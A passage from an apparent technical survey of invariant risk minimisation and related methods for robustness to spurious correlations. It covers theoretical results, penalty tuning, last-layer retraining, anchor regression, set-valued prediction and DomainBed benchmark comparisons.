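- **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, any classifier that a learner computes from the data and that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least one half.

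The value of $\theta_2$ must not be too negative. The first claim also holds only if the two environments differ, since identical environments would contain no information about which direction is spurious.

### Why the invariant rule cannot be found

The proof is easiest to follow when $\theta_2 = 0$, so that the second environment contains no spurious signal. The first step is to show that any classifier the learner might output can be treated as a weighted sum of the training examples, $\mathbf{w} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. This holds because the data contain no information about the parts of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ that lie outside the span of the training inputs. Those parts therefore point in random directions relative to the classifier, and in a space of very many dimensions their overlap with it is negligible.

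A classifier that summed only the second environment's examples would have almost no overlap with $\mu_s$ and would be robust, but it would not separate the first environment's examples with the required margin. The noise in different examples is almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so only the core signal would help classify the first environment's examples, and it is too weak under the theorem's conditions. To fit them, the classifier has to include some of each, at least on average, and each one adds a little of $\mu_s$.

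For a classifier of length 1, with the noise scaled so that each noise vector also has a length of about 1, the weights on the first environment add up to at least about $N_1\gamma$. Those on the second add up to at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$. Up to constant factors, this gives

$$\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mu_s}{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mu_c} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \cdot \frac{N_1 \gamma}{N_1 \gamma + \sqrt{N_2}}.$$

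With $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$ and $\gamma = 1/120$, the second factor is 0.4. Ignoring constants, the ratio exceeds 1 and the classifier fails once $r_s^2$ is more than 2.5 times $r_c^2$.

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the invariant classifier $\mathbf{w} = \mu_c$ classifies every training example correctly with high probability, and with a positive margin. But most of $\mu_c$ lies outside the span of the training inputs, and many other classifiers fit the data with similar or larger margins. No algorithm can reliably tell which one is invariant, however much computation it uses. The theorem requires random directions because if $\mu_c$ were fixed in advance, an algorithm could ignore the data and output it.

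The theorem shows that such settings exist, not that every interpolating network fails. It covers only linear classifiers, although Wald and colleagues believe it extends to nonlinear ones. It is strongest when one environment has far fewer examples than the other or when the margin is large. With balanced data or a very small margin, it holds only if the spurious signal is much stronger than the core signal. The assumption of random directions also fits a pretrained network less well, because pretraining may have provided information about which directions are useful.

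### Enforcing invariance in a second stage

The algorithm in the theorem's first claim avoids the problem by learning features and enforcing invariance on separate data. It splits each environment's examples in half. In the first stage, it averages $yx$ over one half of each environment to get one classifier per environment, $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$. These classifiers may interpolate the examples they were trained on.

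In the second stage, the algorithm uses the other half of the data to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for the final classifier $v_1 \mathbf{w}_1 + v_2 \mathbf{w}_2$. It maximises the average margin while requiring that the larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ is 1 and that the average output on examples with label $+1$ is the same in both environments. Two parameters are too few to memorise hundreds of new examples, so the classifier cannot satisfy the constraint by fitting the data perfectly, as the network usually can.

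Apart from noise, $\mathbf{w}_1$ equals $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ equals $\mu_c + \theta_2 \mu_s$. With unlimited data, the second constraint requires $v_1 + \theta_2 v_2 = 0$, which removes the spurious direction. If $\theta_2 = 0.5$, for example, the solution is $v_1 = -0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$, which combine to give $0.5\mu_c$. The method thus works even if the spurious correlation has the same sign in both environments, as in the coloured-digit task. Wald and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples.

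The experiments compared the two-stage algorithm with ordinary training, IRMv1, V-REx, group DRO and two methods that match feature distributions. The simulated data had 800 examples with $\theta = 1$ and 100 with $\theta = 0$, and each run was repeated with 15 random seeds. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had clearly lower robust error than ordinary training. Beyond about 100 dimensions, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage shrank as the dimension grew. IRMv1 eventually gave almost the same results as ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm did not fit the training data perfectly and kept its robust accuracy.

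An experiment on Waterbirds used logistic regression on 50 to 2,500 random combinations of features from a fixed ResNet-18. It penalised the difference between the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed on land and the share it missed on water. The penalty reduced this difference as long as the classifier did not fit the training data perfectly, but had no effect from about 1,000 combinations upwards. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of combinations. Both stages used the full training set, so held-out data cannot explain this reduction. It probably came from the small number of parameters in the second stage.

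### Sampling noise and the penalty weight

Invariance penalties are hard to use even when the network does not interpolate. With a finite sample, a rule that is exactly invariant in the population is almost never exactly invariant in the data. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments of the two-bit task, all with shape noise of 0.25. To imitate sampling error, they change the shape noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and alter the colour noise similarly. An error of 0.005 is typical for a sample of about 7,500. The best weight on the shape bit is then 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third. Because no single weight is optimal in all three, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the exact gradient constraint.

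A very large penalty weight therefore favours a useless solution. With 25,000 examples per environment and half the squared error as the loss, the ideal shape-only rule has an expected penalty of about $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ in each environment from sampling noise alone. With $\lambda = 10^6$, which Kamath and colleagues used, this adds 7.5 to the objective. The rule's loss is only 0.125 lower per environment than the loss from always outputting zero.

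If $\lambda$ is too small, the objective favours predictors that use colour. Kamath and colleagues suggest that letting $\lambda$ grow at a suitable rate with the sample size might recover the population solution, but they know of no principled way to choose it. In the original experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 by a score that included accuracy in the test environment, which a user would not have.

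### Learning features before enforcing invariance

The penalty also interferes with the learning of features, so choosing $\lambda$ well is not enough. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods on the coloured digits, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr. They tried five penalty weights for each method and used test accuracy to choose the penalty weight and the stopping point. All nine failed when training started from a randomly initialised network.

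Most researchers therefore train normally at first and switch on the penalty later. This helped, but the result depended on how long the normal training lasted, and too much of it could lower test accuracy by more than 20 points. Even the best runs fell short of the 72.1% that a network reached when trained on shape alone.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou started from a network that had already learned to use only shape. They trained it further with six of the methods, each at the largest penalty weight in the range. Test accuracy fell as training continued, because the networks drifted towards using colour. Penalties strong enough to prevent a network from learning the right features were still too weak to stop it from losing them. Some objectives also have spurious solutions of the kind that Kamath and colleagues describe, which may have contributed to the drift.

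The remedy they propose is to construct a wide range of features first, using an algorithm they call Bonsai:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then split the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimise the higher of its losses on these two sets. The features of the first network do badly on the second set, so the new network has to find others.
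3. Split the data again according to the new network's errors, add the two new sets to the collection and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, each through its own linear layer, so that a single representation contains all their features.

An invariance method then starts from this representation. V-REx reached a test accuracy of 53.1% from random weights, 69.3% after ordinary pretraining and 70.3% after Bonsai. IRMv1 reached 54.0%, 68.9% and 66.5% respectively, so Bonsai did slightly worse than ordinary pretraining, although a variant of Bonsai reached 69.9%. Bonsai learns further features from the first network's errors, so it stops if that network makes no errors on either the training or the validation data. It therefore cannot help when a spurious feature predicts the label perfectly in all the training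 environments.

### Batch size and network width

Another obstacle is the amount of data in each training step. Most experiments on the coloured digits followed the original implementation, which computes every gradient on all 50,000 training images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared this with batches of 1,024 images for seven variants of IRM. They measured accuracy in 19 test environments, with colour noise from 0.05 to 0.95, because the ranking of methods can depend on the test environment. For instance, the IRM game did better than IRMv1 at the usual colour noise of 0.9, but worse below 0.4.

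| Method | Average accuracy, full batch | Average accuracy, small batches | Best minus worst environment, full batch | Best minus worst environment, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| IRM game | 65.7% | 67.7% | 8.8 points | 1.7 points |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 68.4% | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

Small batches improved the accuracy of all seven methods, by about 1.4 points on average. They also did better than three techniques designed to improve training with large batches. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape poor local minima. The gains are modest but larger than the variation between runs. The differences between methods largely disappeared, so some earlier rankings may have reflected the batch size more than the objective.

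Increasing width had the opposite effect, with almost all the methods losing accuracy when the networks had more than the customary 390 units per hidden layer. Wider networks may memorise the mislabelled digits more easily, which could explain the loss, but the experiment did not test this.

### Retraining the last layer

Ordinary training may already produce the features that an invariant predictor needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy on normal test images and on images with a plain grey background.

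| Background matches the bird in training | Normal test images | Grey background at test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds well once the background was removed. It had learned the relevant features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer. It fits a regularised logistic regression to the network's final features, using a small set of held-out examples in which every group is equally common. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the method matches or outperforms the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks. It also reduced large ImageNet models' reliance on backgrounds and textures after a few minutes of training on a single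 processor.

Retraining the last layer worked significantly less well on examples from the original training set than on held-out data. This fits the argument about vanishing penalties, because a network's features may already separate the examples it was trained on, including those it memorised. The balance between groups also matters. Logistic regression on a ResNet-50's 2,048 final features may be able to fit a small held-out set perfectly, but in a balanced set the spurious feature does not predict the label.

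Retraining also requires that the network has already learned the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a second object below, similar to those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining recovered the lower object almost as accurately as a network trained on that object alone. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the original network misclassified every example in its worst group. Retraining still worked well in this case if the lower object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

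The most restrictive condition is the need for a balanced dataset. Someone has to know what the spurious feature is, label it and find enough examples in which it disagrees with the class. A learner with only the two training environments of the coloured-digit task has no balanced dataset, because colour agrees with the label in most examples from both. It could build one by subsampling if it knew that colour was spurious, but IRM was meant to work without that knowledge. Many competing methods similarly need validation data rich in minority examples to choose their settings.

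Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

The choice of validation data also matters for regularisation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that linear regression with ordinary training has a trade-off between test loss on the training distribution and reliance on a spurious feature. Some reliance can lower that loss. Someone who tunes regularisation strength on data from the training distribution may therefore choose a model that relies more on the spurious feature, even if a more robust setting is available.

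## When an invariant predictor is the wrong target

A method that enforces invariance perfectly can still produce a less accurate predictor than one that ignores invariance. In the two-bit version of the coloured-digit task, the invariant rule uses only shape and is right 75% of the time in every environment. A colour-only rule is more accurate wherever colour disagrees with the label less than 25% of the time, as in both training environments. The shape-only rule is more accurate only where colour disagrees more often than that, as in the test environment, where it disagrees 90% of the time.

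The value of this protection depends on how likely such a shift is. Suppose a new environment resembles either the training pool, where colour is right 85% of the time, or the reversed test environment. Using shape instead of colour lowers accuracy by 10 points in the first case and raises it by 65 points in the second. Shape therefore has the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of a reversal exceeds 10/75, or about 13%.

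### An invariant prediction with a varying loss

IRM's constraint keeps the best prediction for each feature value the same across environments, but lets the frequency of each value vary. An invariant predictor can therefore have low loss in training and high loss elsewhere. In the earlier counterexample from Kamath and colleagues, IRM selects the worse of two invariant features for this reason.

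One can picture the two features as medical tests that come out negative (−1), inconclusive (0) or positive (+1). The label is $+1$ or $-1$. The first test gives each result a third of the time in every environment. The second is inconclusive with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$ and gives each of the other results with probability $1/3 - \theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. For either test, the expected label given a result $x$ is $0.3x$ everywhere, so a positive result always means the same thing. With half the squared error as the loss, predicting $0.3x$ gives

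$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - 0.09\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\big),$$

which rises as inconclusive results become more common.

| $\theta$ | Second test is inconclusive | Loss using the first test | Loss using the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 13% | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| −0.05 | 23% | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| 0.30 | 93% | 0.470 | 0.497 |

If the first two rows are the training environments, IRM selects the second test, which is nearly useless in the last row. Minimising the worst training loss also selects the second test. V-REx ranks the first test above the second only if the penalty weight exceeds about 2,700, because the training losses are so close together.

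A stricter requirement, that the joint distribution of label and feature be the same in every environment, would settle the matter in favour of the first test, because the loss could not then vary. However, no predictor can meet this requirement when label frequencies differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the full set of environments.

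### When only the inputs shift

If $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same everywhere, the whole input already yields an invariant predictor, and ordinary training and IRM have the same target. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare how many examples each needs to reach it. They assume a finite set of $|H|$ candidate predictors that includes the target, and environments with the same support. Let $L$ bound the loss and $L'$ the gradient in the IRM penalty. To bring the risk within $\nu$ of the lowest possible with probability $1 - \delta$, ordinary training needs at most

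$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2} \ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples. For IRM with a penalty of up to $\varepsilon$ allowed, the corresponding number is the larger of

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2} \ln\frac{4|H|}{\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With a million candidates, $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = \varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are about 14,000 for ordinary training and 14,600 for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that neither method clearly wins. That conclusion depends on a loose constraint, since tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises IRM's bound to about 590,000.

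The tie also requires that the candidate functions include the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a learner restricted to linear rules $vX$ when the label is $X^2$. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in another. The best slope is 0.75 in the first and 1.61 in the second, so IRM can only return $v = 0$, although $X$ completely determines the label. This solution has a squared error of 0.2 in the first environment and 6.2 in the second. Ordinary training on the pooled data finds $v = 1.5$, with an error of 0.2 in both. For such limited models, Arjovsky and colleagues would use cross-validation to lower the penalty weight and fall back on ordinary training.

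When the label causes some of the inputs, or a hidden variable influences both, ordinary training keeps using the spurious features even with unlimited data. In the linear case, Ahuja and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples bring IRM's weights within order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the causal ones. The guarantee also requires many environments. With $n$ inputs, $2n$ sufficiently varied environments are enough for a linear relation, but a polynomial of degree $p$ needs on the order of $n^p$. For ten inputs, that is 20 environments for a linear relation and on the order of 1,000 for a cubic one.

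They tested these predictions on four versions of the coloured digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images:

- **Input shift.** The digit alone determines the label, without noise. Colour is correlated with the label only because images with matching colours are more likely to enter the training data. Ordinary training and IRM had similar test errors.
- **Label causes colour.** In the original task, IRM did much better than ordinary training at test.
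- **Hidden common cause.** Colour records, with some noise, whether the label was flipped. A network that combines digit and colour can undo the flip and be right 80% to 90% of the time in training, but only 10% at test. The test error was about 70% for ordinary training and 45% for IRM, while the best invariant rule has 25%.
- **A mixture of the last two mechanisms.** IRM again did better.

An error of 45% is barely better than guessing, so IRM's advantage in the third version has little practical use. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations from a hidden cause may take more data to remove. They also suggest that many standard image benchmarks resemble the first version, because people label the images by looking at them.

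### Matching the distribution of features

Many domain adaptation methods pursue another kind of invariance and require the features to have the same distribution in every environment. Differing label frequencies then force errors, as an earlier example showed, and the general bound takes one line. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of examples with label 1 in two environments. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts label 1 for the same share $q$ of inputs in each. Its error in environment $e$ is at least $|q - p_e|$, so

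$$\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_2 \;\geq\; |q - p_1| + |q - p_2| \;\geq\; |p_1 - p_2|.$$

The bound holds even if the inputs completely determine the label. In that case, a perfect classifier satisfies IRM's constraint but fails the matching requirement, because the distribution of its outputs changes with the label frequencies.

Matching feature distributions across environments can fail even when label frequencies are equal. Sick patients at one hospital may get the same features as healthy patients at the other, so the distributions match but the classes are swapped. Matching features separately within each class prevents this swap and allows label frequencies to differ, but a learner can check the match only in environments where it has labels.

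Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured whether matched features help in practice. They split a network's error in new environments into four parts:

1. the error in the training environments;
2. the additional error of the best last layer for the new environments alone, which is high if the features no longer separate the classes;
3. the additional error if one last layer has to serve both the training and the new environments;
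4. the additional error because the learner chose its last layer without seeing the new environments.

They also tested how well a linear classifier could predict an example's environment from its features. In one dataset, a version of MNIST, each environment has its own random colour for each of three digits. Every method, including ordinary training, made the training environments indistinguishable. This was not enough to generalise to a new environment, which usually remained easy to distinguish and where the error was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment. At the right penalty strength, it made all the environments indistinguishable and had an error of 9%.

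Their other dataset, Camelyon17, contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, labelled by whether they show a tumour. Tumours are equally common in the images from every hospital, so the bound above does not apply. Across models, how distinguishable the hospitals were did not correlate with the error at new ones. In the better models, the second part of the error was usually the largest, meaning that the features themselves separated the classes less well at the new hospital.

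Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only the last layer.

| Training on Camelyon17 | Error at the validation hospital | Error at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary training, frozen features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| IRM, frozen features | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The hospitals were easy to tell apart from the frozen features, so a low error does not require feature distributions to match across hospitals. The table does not show that matching them does harm, because pretraining alone could explain the improvement, and Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear. They also measured the distribution of the features, not the relation between features and label that IRM is meant to hold fixed.

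### When nobody has recorded the environments

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting such data on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the learner is meant to find.

A common way to infer environments is to take a reference model that is expected to rely on the spurious feature and split the examples into two environments, those it gets right and those it gets wrong. This works well on the pooled coloured digits if the reference model predicts from colour alone. Colour then always matches the label in one environment and never in the other, while shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in both, so IRM would discard colour and keep shape.

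The same procedure backfires if the reference model relies on the stable feature. In the task Kamath and colleagues used against IRMv1, shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time and colour 22.5% on average, so an accurate reference model uses shape. Shape is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while colour is wrong 22.5% of the time in both. IRM would therefore use colour and be right only 10% of the time at test, compared with 90% for ordinary training.

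No cleverer way of splitting the data can avoid this in general, because two different situations can produce exactly the same pooled data. Consider two features, A and B, whose errors are independent given the label:

| | A is wrong in the two environments | B is wrong in the two environments | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 25%, 25% | 10%, 20% | A |
| Situation 2 | 20%, 30% | 15%, 15% | B |

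In both situations, A is wrong 25% of the time in the pooled data and B is wrong 15% of the time, still independently, so a learner that sees only the pooled data has to output the same rule in both. Suppose the unstable feature is wrong 90% of the time at test. Following A is then right 75% of the time in situation 1 and 10% in situation 2, while following B is right 10% of the time in situation 1 and 85% in situation 2.

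Distinguishing invariant features from spurious ones requires something beyond the pooled data. This could be a record that varies with the environment, such as the date or place of collection, or an assumption, such as that spurious features are easier to learn. Even environment labels do not help if the spurious feature is equally reliable in every training environment.

### Bounding the shift

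If an unstable feature's correlation with the label can weaken but never vanish or reverse, discarding the feature loses useful information. Suppose colour noise in the two-bit task never exceeds some bound $b$ below one half. With squared error, ordinary training in an environment with colour noise $b$ would learn the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss. That predictor's loss grows with colour noise, so its worst case is at $b$, where no other predictor has a lower loss.

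With $b = 0.4$, this predictor outputs 0.64 when both bits are $+1$ and 0.33 when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. Its loss, measured as half the squared error, is at most 0.364 and falls to 0.295 when colour noise is 0.1, while the invariant rule's loss is 0.375 at every level of colour noise. The invariant rule has the lowest worst-case loss only if colour noise can reach one half.

Anchor regression applies the same idea to linear models, using an outside variable such as the tax in the earlier example of prices and quantities. Take $X = A + \xi_X$ and $Y = \beta X + \xi_Y$, where $A$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, both noise terms have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the variance of $A$ may rise to $\gamma$ at test, the worst-case error of the rule $bX$ is

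$$(\beta - b)^2(\gamma + 1) + 1.6(\beta - b) + 1,$$

which is lowest at $b = \beta + 0.8/(\gamma + 1)$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, with a slope of $\beta + 0.4$ and an error of 0.68. As $\gamma$ grows, the slope approaches the causal value $\beta$, whose error is always 1. For $\gamma = 9$, the best slope has an error of 0.94, while the least-squares slope has 1.96. The user has to choose $\gamma$, and the protection covers only shifts that act through $A$.

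### Most environments instead of the worst

Suppose one rule has an error of 20% in 19 of 20 environments and 80% in the last, while another has an error of 30% in all of them. Worst-case training selects the second rule, although the first has a lower error in all but one environment.

Quantile risk minimisation (Eastwood and colleagues, 2022) instead minimises a chosen quantile of the risk across environments. At the 90% quantile it would choose the first rule. According to Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, the method assumes that environments are drawn from a distribution. A high quantile would be hard to estimate from a handful of training environments. Even at a high quantile, the selected rule may fail badly in the remaining environments.

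### Adapting to the test environment

An unstable feature is still useful if the learner can find out how it behaves in the new environment. In the two-bit task, the learner can do this from unlabelled test inputs. Shape and colour agree in a fraction $0.75 - 0.5\beta$ of examples, where $\beta$ is the colour noise, so an agreement rate of 30% implies a colour noise of 0.9. The learner can then predict the opposite of the label that colour suggests and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the invariant rule. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the estimated colour noise is about 0.03.

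This approach still needs the invariant feature as a reference point. Shape and colour would also agree 30% of the time if colour noise were 0.1 and shape noise had risen to 0.75, and reversing the colours would then be right only 10% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the errors of shape and colour are independent given the label, and the learner needs a batch of test inputs before it predicts.

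### Returning a set of labels

When the correct label for the same input differs between environments, a predictor could return a set of labels instead of one. Tsibulsky and colleagues require such a predictor to include each label in at least 90% of the cases where it is correct, in as many environments as possible. The sets must also be small, because returning every label would meet the 90% target without giving the user any information.

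Success in the training environments does not automatically carry over. With two or more inputs, linear set predictors can produce every pattern of success and failure on arbitrarily many environments. Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian given the label, with a covariance that differs between environments only in scale. With $K$ labels and $d$ inputs, the number of training environments is then of order

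$$\frac{K^2\,(d + \log(K/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of new environments that may miss the target and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. Three labels, ten inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ give about 12,700 environments before constants.

Their practical method, SET-COVER, trains a network to keep the sets small and puts more weight on any label that falls short of the target in some training environment. They compare it with a simpler method, robust conformal prediction, which starts from an ordinary classifier. For each label and training environment, this method finds the score threshold that meets the target, then includes a label in the set if its score passes any of that label's thresholds.

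The table covers tissue images from different patients (Camelyon), satellite images from different regions and years (FMoW) and camera-trap photographs from different locations (iWildCam). For FMoW and iWildCam, it includes only the three most common classes. Each cell gives the share of new environments that met the 90% target, followed by the median set size.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
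|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 63%, 1.00 | 93%, 1.79 | 71%, 1.05 |
| FMoW | 8%, 1.00 | 43%, 1.17 | 72%, 1.10 |
| iWildCam | 71%, 1.00 | 86%, 2.00 | 82%, 1.01 |

The gain on FMoW is large for such small sets. On Camelyon, SET-COVER's advantage over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs, and the robust conformal method met the target mostly by returning both possible labels. The new environments in these tests came from the same pool as the training environments, as the guarantee assumes.

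Prediction sets offer less protection when a correlation reverses. In the two-bit task, a predictor could return one label when shape and colour agree and both labels when they disagree. It would miss the right label only when both bits are wrong, which happens 5% of the time in the first training environment and 2.5% in the second. At test, it would return both labels 70% of the time and still miss the right label 22.5% of the time, only slightly better than the shape-only rule's 25% error.

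### Where correlations may reverse

These alternatives all require extra information, such as a bound on the shift, many environments from a common source or a batch of test inputs. Invariance makes most sense where none of this is available and a reversed correlation would do serious harm. Medical diagnosis is the clearest candidate. A 2020 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, cited by Ahuja and colleagues, found that models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on cues such as the source of the image instead of signs of disease in the lungs. At the next hospital, the source of an image could have any relationship to the disease.

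When shifts can be arbitrarily large, the invariant rule can be the only acceptable one, as in the three-variable regression. In the calculation at the start of this section, all errors were equally harmful. If an error in a reversed environment instead does five times as much harm, for instance because nobody expects the system to fail, the invariant rule is preferable once the chance of a reversal exceeds about 3%, rather than 13%.

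Accuracy may not be the only goal. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using demographic groups as environments, so that the best way to treat people with similar relevant features is the same in every group. A user might accept some loss of accuracy for this consistency.

In these settings, a predictor must be accurate as well as stable. Tsibulsky and colleagues argue that a diagnostic system with 60% accuracy may be of no practical use, however stable it is across patient populations. The case for invariance is therefore strongest when the invariant features predict well on their own.

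## What comparisons on realistic data have measured

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several environments, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed that runs such methods under identical conditions. Their first comparison, from July 2020, covered nine methods, including ordinary training, and required training 45,900 networks. The version published in 2021 covered fourteen methods and required training about 58,000. The numbers below come from the 2021 version unless stated otherwise.

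### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Each environment is held out in turn for testing, and a network is trained on the others. For the five photographic and artistic datasets, the network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training, IRM and CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments.

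| Dataset | What differs between environments | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Link between colour and label | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Rotated digits | Angle of rotation | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
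| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 46.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | Style of image | 40.9% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Average | | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |

CORAL had the highest average accuracy of the fourteen methods, less than one point above ordinary training. IRM averaged below ordinary training almost entirely because of DomainNet, where its result also varied considerably between repetitions. On the other six datasets, it trailed by an average of only a quarter of a point. V-REx and group DRO averaged 65.6% and 64.8%, and both also scored about seven points below ordinary training on DomainNet.

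These results depend on how one chooses a method's settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of the penalty. The usual approach is to try many settings and keep the one that does best on validation data, but a learner in this problem has no data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is therefore incomplete, because any such rule rests on an assumption about how test data relate to training data. They compared three rules:

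- **Validation data from the training environments.** This assumes that the test environment resembles them. The table above uses this rule.
- **Leaving out one training environment at a time.** This assumes that all environments come from a common source.
- **Validation data from the test environment.** They do not consider this a valid way to compare methods and include it only to show how much better choices could help. They limit it to one look at the finished network for each setting, so nobody can stop training at the best moment.

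The study gave every method the same budget of 20 random hyperparameter settings for each test environment. It repeated the whole procedure three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the error bars include variation from the random search.

| Method | Training environments | One environment left out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
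| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules, but in their results CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under the rule that leaves one environment out. They also report that no improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level, although a test with three repetitions has little power to detect a difference of a point or two.

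The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training on the five non-digit datasets by 3.7 points, and adding random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images raised it by another half point. On the camera-trap images, the two changes together raised accuracy from 35.0% to 46.1%. Some earlier claims of progress may therefore rest on comparing a new method with a weak version of ordinary training. The stronger version averaged 81.9% on four datasets, while the best published competitors on each averaged 81.6%. One of those competitors had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it. They add that their result does not refute the earlier work, because other methods might also gain from stronger implementations.

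### What the tie can mean

The coloured digits show how a tie between IRM and ordinary training can come from the rule for choosing settings. A classifier that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in all three environments, but both methods averaged about 52%. Accuracy of 73% in each of the two ordinary environments and 10% in the reversed one would give that average. When settings were chosen on the test environment, IRM rose to 67.7% and ordinary training only to 57.8%. In the 2020 version, those figures were 70.2% and 58.5%.

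IRM gives up accuracy in the training environments in exchange for stability, so choosing the settings with the highest accuracy on those environments favours the runs where the penalty had the least effect. Choosing settings by accuracy on a held-out training environment should in principle do better, but it gave IRM only 40.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. With three environments, one of which is the test, holding out another leaves each trial network only one to train on. An invariance penalty cannot work as intended in that case because it needs at least two environments to compare.

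On each of the other six datasets, IRM's average was below that of ordinary training, even with settings chosen on the test environment. IRM may be too weak, for the reasons given in earlier sections. Or the datasets may contain no shift for it to correct, since the environment changes the true relation between image and label only in the coloured digits. The scores are also equal partly because many of the methods become ordinary training as their penalty weight approaches zero, so a search over settings can recover ordinary training whenever the penalty hurts performance.

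Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the tasks are reasonable, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons rather than train only on photographs. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as better tests.

### WILDS and later benchmarks

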